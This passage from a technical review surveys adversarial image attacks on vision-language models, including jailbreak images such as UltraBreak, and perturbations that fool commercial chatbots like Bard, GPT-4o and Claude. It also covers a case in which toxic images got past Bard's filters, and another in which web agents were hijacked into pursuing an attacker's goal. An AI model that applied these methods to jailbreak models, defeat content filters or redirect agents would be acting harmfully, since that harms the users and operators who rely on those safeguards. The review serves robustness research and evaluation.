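Embedding-matching attacks seem to transfer to other models better than attacks on the whole model do. Bailey and colleagues noted that Zhao and colleagues' images and a later set aimed at Google's Bard had both worked on models the attackers had no access to. Researchers have since misled newer commercial models about what a picture shows. This seems odd, because embedding matching uses less information about the language model.

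Part of the reason is that the attacks have different goals. Describing an ambulance is normal behavior for a model trained to describe pictures, whereas a jailbreak has to overcome safety training. This can't explain everything, because Bailey and colleagues' attacks also failed to transfer when the target was a harmless exact sentence or a false fact, and Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed even on models without safety training. Bailey and colleagues' own distinction between changing what the model sees and giving it a hidden instruction fits these results better.

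The 2017 captioning attack by Chen and colleagues supports this reading. It was also end to end, and its images transferred to a second, closely related captioner, so attacking end to end doesn't by itself prevent transfer.

The choice of surrogate encoder also matters. Several chat models use CLIP's ViT-L/14, so an attack on that encoder reaches all of them. With a budget of 8, Mei and colleagues reduced caption scores to 3.7 on LLaVA-1.5 and 3.6 on OpenFlamingo, whose connectors and language models are quite different. The effect was much smaller on models with other encoders, even at a budget of 16. Scores fell from 96.7 to 55.2 on MiniGPT-4 but only from 138.5 to 131.2 on Qwen-VL. Ordinary embedding matching therefore doesn't guarantee transfer either, although perturbations computed on specially hardened encoders transferred better. Sharing an encoder with the target did not help the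 jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues transfer, so the surrogate's encoder can't explain their poor transfer.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, look for the answer in the part of the model after the encoder. They start with two networks that give identical outputs but represent the input differently. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x and w is a fixed weight vector. The second represents the input as Q⁻¹φ(x) and reads it with the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, so the two changes cancel. Any change to x therefore changes both outputs equally. But if an attacker adds a vector δ to the internal representation, the output changes by w · δ in the first network and by w · Qδ in the second.

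If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and the attacker picks the best δ for the first network, the effect on the second is on average about √(2/(πH)) times as large. For H = 4,096, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to push the output the wrong way as the right way. Gupta and colleagues argue that images act on a language model in this way, by disturbing its internal state, while typed text is its real input. In their tests, typed jailbreaks did transfer between chat models, with success rates from 0% to 100% depending on the model attacked.

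But the attacker changes pixels, which every model receives in the same form, so by the first half of the proof, an attack that worked on one model would also work on any other that computed the same function. The models must therefore respond differently to the attack image, and the rotation argument doesn't explain why.

Gupta and colleagues provide more helpful measurements, comparing how pairs of models represented 100 small photographs. Right after the connector, no two models had similar representations. By the last layer, models built on the same language model represented the photographs similarly. When the researchers optimised the connector's output directly, without going through pixels, the resulting attacks transferred. This suggests that transfer fails at the connector. The researchers could compare only models with vectors of equal length, and they acknowledge that their similarity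 measures may not capture everything that matters for an attack.

These measurements suggest why the two kinds of image differ. Each connector learns from ordinary pictures to turn the encoder's output into something its own language model can use. If the altered image has nearly the same patch tokens as a real photograph of an ambulance, every connector trained on that encoder should handle it like the photograph, however different their internal codes are. A jailbreak image's tokens need not resemble those of any real picture. Training doesn't make two connectors handle such an input the same way unless they started out the same and saw nearly the same data, as in Schaeffer and colleagues' nearly identical models. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly, but it would account for most of the pattern.

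It also fits the most successful attempt so far to make end-to-end jailbreaks transfer. Cui and colleagues blame earlier failures on overfitting to the surrogate. Their attack, UltraBreak, randomly moves, rotates and resizes the image during optimisation, and penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also relaxes the target by averaging all word vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each word, and bringing this average close to the vectors of the desired reply, rather than requiring exact words. An unrestricted image optimised this way on Qwen2-VL contains visible shapes that resemble writing, which Cui and colleagues think many models recognise. Bailey and colleagues had seen text and objects emerge similarly when they placed their perturbation at random positions.

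UltraBreak raised compliance with AdvBench requests on five other open models from 6.0% to 52.2%. The typed part of the attack also tells the model how to begin its answer, and on LLaVA-1.6 that text achieved 91.2% without any image, against 92.9% with it. On three of the other models the image did most of the work:

| Victim | Typed part alone | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 10.4% | 71.9% |
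| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 2.1% | 30.0% |

These are large effects from a single surrogate, and they show that Schaeffer and colleagues' negative result depends on the optimisation method, as they had warned it might. The evidence on commercial models is more limited. Average success on a milder set of requests rose from 20% to 32% across three small models, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Cui and colleagues don't report results on these models for the typed part alone, so the image may have contributed little or nothing to the rise.

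Some of the remaining conflict comes from how the papers measure success. When Bailey and colleagues trained an image on two models, the loss on a third, BLIP-2, fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4. The image had moved BLIP-2 towards the target sentence, but the exact-match success rate was still 0%. Zhao and colleagues' average similarity scores would have reflected that kind of shift. Stricter scoring can't explain why Schaeffer and colleagues found so little, however, because they used a graded score and would have noticed partial success.

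## When the victim's encoder is unknown: early transfer attempts, 2023 to 2024, and their later re-tests

Jailbreak images computed using one model rarely worked on another, but getting a commercial chatbot to misdescribe a picture is a more modest goal. Developers of these chatbots usually don't disclose which vision encoder they use, so the attacker has to compute the perturbation on open encoders and hope that the hidden one responds similarly.

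### Google's Bard in September 2023

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, tried the easier, untargeted version of the attack, with no target image:

maximise Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x + δ) − fᵢ(x)‖² subject to |δⱼ| ≤ 16 for every pixel value j

The sum is over three surrogates: the image encoders of CLIP and BLIP-2, and a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The optimiser randomly altered the image's frequency spectrum as it ran, to keep the perturbation from depending on the quirks of any one encoder. It also favoured solutions that are close to an optimum for every surrogate and still work after small changes.

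The researchers altered 100 photographs and asked Bard to describe them. An attack counted as successful only if Bard misidentified the main object. Mistakes about colour, number or background didn't count. The researchers then gave the same images to three other chatbots.

| Chatbot | Main object wrong | Image refused | Main object wrong, unaltered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 22% | 5% | 0% |
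| Bing Chat | 26% | 30% | 2% |
| GPT-4V | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| ERNIE Bot | 86% | 0% | 4% |

Bard described a stone castle as two men and a panda's face as a woman's. Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four, but a difference of four images is too small to rank it above Bing Chat. Refusals also complicate the comparison. Of the images each chatbot agreed to describe, Bing Chat got 37% wrong and Bard 23%. GPT-4V refused none, and Dong and colleagues attribute its higher rate of 45% to vague descriptions of images that Bing Chat would have rejected as noisy. In some of these cases, GPT-4V may therefore have failed to make out the picture rather than confidently misidentified it.

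Attacks worked better with several surrogates. In a smaller test with 20 photographs, single encoders fooled Bard on at most one image, pairs on two or three, and all three together on four. These counts are small, but later experiments also found that success rose with the number of surrogates.

Dong and colleagues also tried an end-to-end attack, which optimised the image so that three open chat models would write a chosen sentence. It worked on Bard for 10% of images. The researchers suggest that vision encoders resemble one another more than language models do, so a perturbation aimed at the encoder is more likely to transfer. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the end-to-end attack had a target sentence while the encoder attack had no target.

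Bard also had filters that rejected faces and violent or pornographic pictures. Open toxicity detectors are often simple classifiers built on CLIP's features, so Dong and colleagues applied the same embedding attack to 100 toxic pictures, and 36% got past the filter. Bard then described some of these correctly, so the perturbation had defeated the filter without preventing a correct description, as an attacker would want. Hiding faces required a different attack, on open face detectors. With a budget of 16, it worked on 4% of high-resolution portraits and 8% of smaller ones. With a budget of 32, those rates rose to 7% and 38%.

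### AnyAttack: a network that writes the perturbation

Making a chatbot describe something the attacker chose is harder. Projected gradient descent also has to start afresh for every pair of images. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, trained a generator network to produce the perturbation in a single pass. If t is the target image, E the encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32 and G the generator, the altered image is

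x′ = x + G(E(t))

and training adjusts G until E(x′) is close to E(t). The loss has the same form as CLIP's own. Within each batch, every altered image must be more similar to its own target than to the other targets. Training needs no captions or labels, because any image can serve as a target and any other image as the source. The generator trained for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million images from the web, with a budget of 16. It then trained further on smaller datasets such as COCO, with two more encoders as additional surrogates.

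The source image x isn't an input to the generator G, so the same perturbation has to work on any photograph. G receives the target only as CLIP's summary vector, which has 512 numbers in this version, and not as the patch tokens that a model like LLaVA uses.

For the commercial test, the researchers took 100 COCO photographs as targets and gave the altered images to Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Each model saw an altered image with a text about its target and rated the text as highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant to the image, rather than describing the image. Either of the first two ratings counted as success. By this measure, AnyAttack succeeded in 31% of cases on Gemini and 38% on GPT-4o mini. The paper also shows altered images that misled Claude and Microsoft Copilot, but gives no rates for them.

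A model that is shown the target text can answer "partially relevant" after finding only a trace of the target. But on the same question, Zhao and colleagues' image matching scored 0% on Gemini and 2% on GPT-4o mini. The models therefore didn't accept every noisy picture, and some information about the target did reach them.

In AnyAttack's captioning tests, open models described the altered images freely, and their captions scored 20.3 on CIDEr against the target's captions for InstructBLIP, 13.3 for BLIP-2 and 5.3 for MiniGPT-4. Good models score above 100 on unaltered COCO photographs, and Mei and colleagues measured 115.5 for LLaVA-1.5. AnyAttack clearly improved on image matching, which scored between 1.6 and 3.6 on the same three models, but most of its captions can't have described the target well.

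### Chain of Attack: captioning the image at every step

*Chain of Attack* (2024) keeps the step-by-step optimisation and adds words to the embedding. For an image I with caption T, it combines the two CLIP embeddings into one:

F = α · f(I) + (1 − α) · g(T)

where f is CLIP's image encoder, g its text encoder and α the weight of the image. The attacker computes F for the source, for the target and for the altered image. As the altered image changes, so does its caption, and a small open captioner writes a new one at every step. The loss rewards similarity to the target's combined embedding and penalises similarity to the source's. In the paper's example, the captions progress from "A bird in the park" to "Two young boys playing baseball on a field".

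A caption is made of discrete words, so the gradient presumably reaches the pixels only through f(I). The new caption still affects each step because it changes the combined embedding that the loss compares with the target.

The experiments used CLIP ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, a budget of 8 and 100 steps. All the victims were open models. GPT-4 compared each description with the source and target captions and gave it 1 if it matched the target, 0.5 if it matched neither and 0 if it still matched the source. The published formula for the targeted success rate is the average of these scores, so an unrelated description counts as half a success.

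The paper also reports how often the model was fooled in either way, which lets readers separate the two. If h is the share of full matches and u is the share that matched neither caption, the targeted rate is h + u/2 and the fooled rate is h + u. Doubling the targeted rate and subtracting the fooled rate gives h.

| Victim | Reported targeted rate | Fooled in either way | Implied full matches |
|---|---|---|---|
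| ViECap | 98.4% | 99.5% | 97.3% |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% | 89.5% |
| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% | 47.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 14.5% | 28.4% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 12.3% | 24.3% | 0.3% |

The correction hardly changes the results for UniDiffuser or for the small captioning models ViECap and SmallCap. For LLaVA, it removes nearly all of the targeted success. The attack made the 7B model describe something unrelated to the photograph in more than a quarter of cases, but the model almost never described the target. Raising the budget from 8 to 32 increased the average similarity between the 7B model's answers and the target sentence only from 48.7 to 49.3, on a scale where unaltered images score 44.6 and an identical answer would score 100.

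### The 2026 re-test

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) ran AnyAttack and *Chain of Attack* as baselines for their own attack in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. They tested each method with 1,000 pairs of source and target images on six commercial models, two each from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families. AnyAttack succeeded in about 36 of 6,000 attempts (0.6%) and *Chain of Attack* in about 6 (0.1%).

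For each pair, the victim described both the altered image and the target image in at most 25 words, without receiving any target text. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 counted as success and a lower score as failure.

Stricter scoring explains almost all of the gap between the original results for *Chain of Attack* and the re-test. The original results already implied a full-match rate below 1% on LLaVA-1.5, and the re-test found 0.4% on the newer LLaVA-1.6. The paper had never tested commercial models, so the re-test's 0.1% on those models doesn't contradict any earlier result. The perturbation budget can't explain the low figure, since Jia and colleagues raised it from 8 to 16.

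AnyAttack's success rate fell further, from 31% and 38% to 0.6%, with the same budget both times. The victims were newer, but their age is unlikely to be the main reason for the drop, because the strongest attack in the same test, Jia and colleagues' own, succeeded in 75.0% of cases on those six models. AnyAttack also averaged only 1.2% across six open models, including 2.3% on LLaVA-1.6.

The change in criterion is a better explanation, and the low CIDEr scores in the original paper support it. An image can contain enough of the target for a model to accept a matching text as partially relevant, but too little for the target to appear in the model's output unprompted. A slightly lower threshold wouldn't have made the attack successful. Its average similarity score in the re-test was 0.027 on the commercial models, so at most 9% of the pairs can have scored 0.3 or more.

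The way Jia and colleagues ran AnyAttack as a baseline may account for part of the gap. They gave it the same five surrogate encoders and the same number of iterations as their own method, and kept its other original settings. But AnyAttack's generator writes a perturbation in one pass, so a number of iterations has no obvious meaning for it, and its long training had used a single CLIP encoder. Researchers also have less reason to tune a rival's method than its inventors did. A re-test with the original generator and both criteria would show how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

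### The untargeted attack held up better

The Bard attack was also re-tested, with a very different result. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from AnyAttack's, ran it against three later commercial models. They used three CLIP encoders as surrogates, randomly transformed the image during optimisation, and halved the original budget to 8. The attack succeeded on 45.7% of images with GPT-4o, 36.9% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 53.3% with GPT-5.4.

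The criterion was looser than Dong and colleagues' rule about the main object. A judge model checked whether the victim's description of the altered photograph could reasonably apply to the unaltered one. When Zhang and colleagues compared four judge models on 100 examples, any two agreed on about 90% of them. They don't report how often the victim misdescribed unaltered photographs, so some of these successes could be ordinary mistakes. Still, these results give no sign that commercial models became harder to mislead between 2023 and 2026.

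The contrast with AnyAttack and *Chain of Attack* follows from the difference in goals. In an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions, far more directions lead away from the original photograph than lead to a particular target. An untargeted perturbation may therefore still ruin the description even if the hidden encoder maps it somewhat differently from the surrogate. A targeted perturbation that slightly misses its target produces a description of something else or of the original picture.

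### Moving the victim's encoder

Zhang and colleagues give two conditions for transfer: the perturbation changes the output of the victim's encoder, and this change alters the text. These conditions help to identify where the attacks failed.

The first condition fails even between closely related encoders. The AnyAttack experiments tested Zhao and colleagues' image matching with CLIP ViT-B/32 as the surrogate. CLIP ViT-B/16, a model of the same family with smaller patches, then ranked captions by similarity to the altered image, and a caption of the target image came first in only 0.4% of cases. AnyAttack's best version reached 14.8%.

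Zhang and colleagues varied the surrogate while attacking LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14. The table gives untargeted success rates for the Bard attack and for their own method, which the next part explains.

| Surrogate | Bard attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 38.4% | 55.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 21.0% | 36.6% |
| SigLIP | 24.6% | 34.2% |
| DINOv2 | 16.4% | 19.6% |

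Like CLIP, SigLIP was trained on images and captions, and it is about as good a surrogate as the smaller CLIP model. DINOv2 was trained on images alone and is the worst surrogate. An encoder's training data seems to matter here at least as much as its size.

A large encoder taken from a chat model isn't necessarily a better surrogate. Mei and colleagues computed untargeted perturbations on the encoders of Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2, but these perturbations rarely affected other models. They attribute this to further training, which moved these encoders' features away from those of standard CLIP. Their evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot in which each encoder's features form a separate cluster. Such plots don't reliably preserve distances between clusters, so the transfer results are better evidence than the plot.

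Combining surrogates helps far more than enlarging the budget. With CLIP ViT-L/14 alone and a budget of 8, Grounding-Driven Attack succeeded on 16.6% of images with GPT-4o and 12.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Doubling the budget raised neither rate above about 20%. Adding two more CLIP encoders and random transformations, with the budget still at 8, raised the rates to 80.0% and 66.8%. Zhang and colleagues changed the surrogates and transformations together on these models, so their separate effects can't be determined, but the combined gain agrees with the small test on Bard.

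### Reaching the text

A change in the encoder's output can still leave the description intact. Besides the comparison of LLaVA with CLIP ViT-L/14 described earlier, where the overlap was no better than chance, Zhang and colleagues compared the top 20% of patches for several other pairs. Converted from the overlap scores in the paper into shares of patches in common, which would be 20% by chance, the results are approximately:

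| Maps compared | Patches in common |
|---|---|
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20% |
| LLaVA and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 20% |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27% |
| SigLIP and CLIP ViT-B/16 | 17% |
| LLaVA and caption-guided map | 36% |
| SigLIP and caption-guided map | 28% |

The caption-guided map best identifies the image regions LLaVA relies on when generating text. It comes from Grad-ECLIP, a method that marks the patches most responsible for the match between an image and its caption in CLIP. In a photograph of a dog on grass, the caption "a dog running" would make the map highlight the dog. When Zhang and colleagues masked the patches this map ranked highest, the victim's caption lost more of its keywords than when they masked the same number of patches at random.

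They then examined VT-Attack, an untargeted method from *Break the Visual Perception* (2024) that disturbs individual patch tokens, the relations between them, and the image's overall meaning. In their tests, it was usually the strongest of the earlier encoder attacks. But the patches whose embeddings it changed most had little to do with the caption. About 23% of them were in the top fifth of the caption-guided map, where chance would give 20%, and the rank correlation between embedding change and the map was 0.05. In one portrait, much of the change was in the background, while patches around the eyes and mouth barely changed.

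This is a plausible partial explanation, but by the later layers of an encoder, every patch token also carries information from other patches, so disturbing the background can affect how the model represents the face. Attention maps are only an indirect measure of what a model uses. Despite its poorly placed perturbations, VT-Attack succeeded on 99.8% of images with OpenFlamingo, compared with 46.0% on LLaVA, although both models use a form of CLIP ViT-L/14. The location of the perturbation was therefore not the only thing that protected LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5's higher-resolution version of the encoder, different connector and different language model may have contributed.

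### Spending the budget on what the caption mentions

Grounding-Driven Attack directs the perturbation towards the regions on the caption-guided map. GPT-4o first writes a short caption of the photograph, although a caption from BLIP-2 works equally well. Grad-ECLIP turns the caption into a relevance value m for every pixel, and the pixel's own limit becomes

ε(pixel) = ε · [ r + (1 − r) · m / m̄ ]

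where m̄ is the average relevance over the image and r, usually 0.2, is the share of the budget that every pixel receives equally. Projected gradient descent then raises a loss with three terms. The first moves the image's embedding away from that of its caption, and the second moves all the tokens away from their original values. The third works phrase by phrase: for each noun phrase, such as "a brown dog", it finds the associated patches and pushes their tokens away from the average they had in the original photograph.

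With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the only surrogate, the attack outperformed VT-Attack on most open models and matched it on OpenFlamingo, where both nearly reached 100%. With three surrogates and random transformations, it did better on all three commercial models.

| Victim | Surrogates | VT-Attack | Grounding-Driven Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | one | 46.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | one | 31.4% | 39.0% |
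| InternVL3 | one | 31.6% | 41.2% |
| BLIP-2 | one | 27.6% | 38.6% |
| Kimi-VL | one | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4o | three | 64.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | three | 58.5% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | three | 63.7% | 81.7% |

Most of the attack's advantage comes from its uneven budget. Zhang and colleagues give the budget as 8, but in their formula 8 is the average over the image. With r = 0.2, a pixel with no relevance may change by 1.6, while a pixel with three times the average relevance may change by 20.8. The other attacks had to stay within 8 at every pixel. When Zhang and colleagues gave every pixel the same limit, their success rates fell to 48.8% on LLaVA, 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 35.4% on InternVL3. These rates range from 0.2 points below VT-Attack's to 3.8 points above.

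The advantage could still be real, since by most measures of visual quality the method's altered images were as close to the originals as VT-Attack's, or slightly closer. But to show that the advantage comes from the caption rather than from larger changes in some places, the experiment would need a version that concentrates the same budget on randomly chosen regions. Zhang and colleagues report that their method aligns much better with the caption-guided map (a rank correlation of 0.60), but this can't settle the question, because the method uses that map to decide where to concentrate the changes.

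They also altered 100 chest X-rays and asked GPT-4.1 to choose one of four diagnoses for each. It was wrong in 61% of cases, but they don't report how often it misdiagnosed the unaltered X-rays. The options included both COVID-19 and a general category for lung opacity, which are hard to tell apart, so GPT-4.1 could have made many of these errors without the alterations.

The attack is untargeted, and Zhang and colleagues leave a targeted version to future work. So their results don't show whether AnyAttack or *Chain of Attack* would have succeeded with a better choice of regions.

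### Agents with a captioner the attacker knows

Some systems contain an open component even when the main model is closed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (2024), Wu, Koh and colleagues studied agents that carry out tasks on websites. The attacker could change each pixel value in a single image on a page by up to 16. An attack counted as successful only if the agent pursued the attacker's goal instead of the user's.

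Some of these agents passed each image through an open captioning model and gave the caption to GPT-4V along with the page. Wu and colleagues attacked this captioner with full access to its weights, and the agent carried out the attacker's goal in 75% of cases. This attack needs no transfer between encoders because GPT-4V receives the captioner's false description as text.

Without the captioner, the attack had to work on GPT-4V's own encoder, which was unknown. Wu and colleagues optimised the image on several CLIP models together to match a target text, and the attack succeeded 21% of the time. The rate rose to 43% when GPT-4V first captioned the images itself, probably because a caption turns an uncertain reading of the image into a plain statement, which the agent then relies on when choosing what to do.

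## Matching crops, patches and single objects, 2024 to 2026

AnyAttack and *Chain of Attack* both rely on CLIP's summary vector, which condenses a whole image into a few hundred numbers. For a 224-pixel image, CLIP's ViT-B/16 computes 196 patch tokens of 768 numbers each, about 150,000 in total, while its summary vector has only 512. The summary can distinguish a photograph of a dog from one of a car, but it doesn't represent each part of the scene separately, so much of the information about objects' positions and fine details is lost.

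*Replace-then-Perturb* (Jang, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph of books, alphabet blocks, pencils, a drawing and an apple. An attacker wants the model to report a baseball in place of the apple. If the attacker matches the summary vector to the words "a baseball", the model reports a baseball but gives odd answers about the objects around it, because the target text doesn't mention them.

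From 2024 on, researchers went beyond matching a summary of the whole image. Some wanted to change one object and leave the rest of the scene alone, and others wanted their attacks to transfer to models with unknown encoders.

### Editing the target image

Jang and colleagues give the attacker a target in which the rest of the scene is intact. CLIPSeg, a model that finds the part of an image that fits a phrase, marks the apple. An image generator then fills the marked area with a baseball. Finally, the attacker perturbs the original photograph so that its patch tokens approach those of the edited one:

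minimise ‖P(x + δ) − P(t)‖ subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here P maps an image to all its patch tokens, x is the original photograph, and t is the edited one. The photographs differ only inside the marked area, so most of the difference that the perturbation has to remove relates to the object.

The researchers also designed an optimiser, Contrastive-Adv. At each step, it randomly rotates, flips and resizes the edited photograph and rearranges the altered photograph's tokens to match. It also rewards distance from the original photograph's tokens.

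They tested the method on LLaVA-1.5 with 100 photographs and 1,001 questions. The answers to about half of the questions should change with the object, and the rest should stay the same. An attack succeeded on a question if LLaVA's answer was at least as similar to the answer for the edited photograph as to the answer for the original. Five models supplied these reference answers, and the majority decided. The success rates in the table are based on similarity measured by BLEU, which scores word overlap.

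| What the attack matches | Optimiser | Budget 4 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, to the target text | ordinary | 43.5% | 55.3% | 60.7% |
| Patch tokens, to the edited photograph | ordinary | 38.3% | 50.5% | 62.5% |
| Patch tokens, to the edited photograph | Contrastive-Adv | 45.7% | 64.9% | 76.8% |

With the ordinary optimiser, patch matching was slightly better than summary matching at a budget of 16 and worse at smaller budgets. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new optimiser. The two attacks also have different targets, since the summary attack aims at a text and the patch attack at a photograph. Matching the summary vector of the edited photograph would separate the effect of the target from the effect of matching patches.

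The scoring is lenient too. An answer unrelated to either reference would count as a success about half the time, so an attack that only confuses the model could score near 50%. With a sentence-similarity model in place of BLEU, the summary attack scored 47.3% and the full method 63.1%.

### Matching features in the connector

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models through Intermediate Projector Guidance*, moved the attack one stage further into the model. BLIP-2's connector, the querying transformer, turns the encoder's output into 32 vectors, which can carry different aspects of the image. The researchers used a copy of this transformer from BLIP-2's first training stage, before it was trained to provide input to a language model. They expected this to make the attack less dependent on any particular language model.

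In that first stage, the transformer learns three tasks, and the attack, called IPGA, turns each of them into a loss:

- bring whichever of the 32 vectors is most similar to the target text closer to it
- make the transformer more likely to generate the target text
- make its classifier judge that the image and the target text belong together.

Generating the text contributed most. A variant, IPGA-R, protects the rest of the scene by finding the three vectors most similar to the target text and penalising any movement of the other 29 from their original values.

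Cao and colleagues tested the attack on photographs paired with questions. For each photograph, GPT-4o made up a false answer to one question, and the attack had to make the model give that answer. A second, unrelated question checked whether the model could still answer correctly about the rest of the scene. Each table cell gives the share of false answers the attack obtained, then the share of unrelated questions the model answered correctly.

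| Victim | Chain of Attack | IPGA | IPGA-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 81.6% / 60.9% | 83.0% / 80.6% | 83.3% / 85.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 64.6% / 65.9% | 66.6% / 70.8% | 66.9% / 74.2% |
| LLaVA | 61.2% / 64.6% | 66.3% / 74.7% | 65.5% / 76.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 72B | 51.6% / 74.0% | 53.9% / 82.3% | 52.4% / 83.4% |
| OpenAI GPT | 18% / 86% | 24% / 87% | 22% / 92% |
| Google Gemini | 8% / 85% | 15% / 91% | 12% / 96% |

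On the open models, IPGA changes the chosen answer only slightly more often than *Chain of Attack* but does much less damage to the other answers. This is what the researchers wanted from finer control. They don't report results for unaltered photographs, so some of the false answers and errors on unrelated questions could be mistakes the models would make without an attack.

Cao and colleagues describe all of these tests as black-box, but for the open models they computed the attack on the victim's own vision encoder, so it only had to transfer to a new connector and language model. Where the encoder was unknown, success was much lower, and IPGA's lead over *Chain of Attack* was six or seven photographs out of 100.

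The captioning experiment by Cao and colleagues also helps explain why image matching barely affected LLaVA in the 2023 study by Zhao, Pang and colleagues, where it covered 2% of the distance between the clean CLIP score and a perfect one. With LLaVA's own encoder and the same budget of 8, image matching raised the score from 0.447 to 0.689, or 44% of the distance. The weak result in 2023 was therefore probably due to a mismatched surrogate. The higher score also means that much of the effect of matching the summary vector can transfer to the patch tokens LLaVA uses. IPGA raised the score only a little further, to 0.708.

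Matching the target text directly scored 0.667, almost as high as matching a picture. This supports the view that text targets did badly in 2023 because they overfitted to the surrogate. It also weakens the case that the modality gap caused text embeddings to fail in the compositional jailbreaks, which also used LLaVA's type of encoder.

### M-Attack: a new crop at every step

Li, Zhao and colleagues addressed transfer to commercial models in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (March 2025). They first examined failed images from earlier attacks. The perturbations had little recognisable structure, and their values were spread almost uniformly over the allowed range. The models often detected a problem with the images but couldn't identify it. Gemini 2.0 described 45% to 76% of the failed images in vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract", depending on the attack.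 GPT-4o did so for 6% to 21%.

Their own method, M-Attack, repeats four operations 300 times:

1. Crop the source: take a random region of the altered image, covering between 50% and 100% of its area, and enlarge it to the full 224 × 224 pixels.
2. Crop the target: do the same with the target image.
3. Compare: run both crops through three CLIP encoders, with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels, and average the three cosine similarities between the summary vectors.
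4. Step: move each pixel value in the source crop by 1 in the direction that raises the average, and keep it within 16 of the original.

In symbols, the attack looks for a perturbation that solves

maximise the average over c, c′ and j of cos( fⱼ(c(x + δ)), fⱼ(c′(t)) )

where c and c′ are random crops and fⱼ is one of the three encoders. M-Attack still uses summary vectors, but each one now summarises part of an image.

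An attack that always shows the encoder the full image can rely on a faint pattern spread over every pixel, whose small effects add up only in that exact arrangement. Cropping breaks the arrangement by removing up to half of the image, shifting the rest relative to the patch grid and enlarging it up to 1.4 times in each direction. To keep resembling the target after cropping, the perturbation needs features that an encoder recognises at different positions and sizes. The outline of a dog's head remains recognisable under these changes much better than finely tuned noise does. UltraBreak, the jailbreak attack that randomly moves and resizes its image, similarly produced visible shapes.

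The crops also determine where the detail builds up. If they are square, even the smallest is 71% as wide as the image, so every crop contains the middle 41% of the width and height. Pixels there receive a gradient at every step, while corner pixels receive one only occasionally. Li and colleagues' heat maps show the perturbation concentrating towards the centre.

They also found evidence that whole-image matching overfits to the surrogates. It produced the highest similarity between the altered image and the target there, but the lowest success rate on the commercial models.

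### Keywords and similarity scores

Li and colleagues measured success in two ways, one of which was keyword matching. People labelled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o checked which of them appeared in the victim model's description of the altered image, accepting close synonyms. The researchers report how often the description matched at least one keyword, more than half of them, and all of them.

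A language model scored how similar the victim's descriptions of the altered and target images were, as in the 2026 re-test of AnyAttack. Here, however, any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The table gives the results for 100 image pairs at a budget of 16.

| Victim | Similarity above 0.3 | At least one keyword | More than half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
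| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 78% | 59% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 35% | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |

Models that reason before they answer resisted the attacks no better than the others. Li and colleagues suggest this is because they reason only in text, using the output of the same vision components. The perturbation budget affected the success rate more than reasoning did. At a budget of 8, M-Attack succeeded on 82% of images against GPT-4o, 46% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

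The headline rate of more than 90% depends heavily on the threshold of 0.3. The instructions to the scoring model reserve scores from 0.3 to 0.5 for descriptions with the same general theme that are not highly similar. Descriptions of the same subject from different perspectives, or with details missing, should score from 0.5 to 0.7. A picture of a cat on a sofa could therefore count as a success for a target showing a dog on a bed. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 pairs and applied several thresholds:

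| Attack and victim | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack, GPT-4o | 86.8% | 61.4% | 39.9% | 23.4% | 5.6% |
| M-Attack, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.3% | 44.4% | 28.4% | 15.0% | 2.2% |
| M-Attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| AnyAttack, GPT-4o | 41.9% | 8.2% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| AnyAttack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

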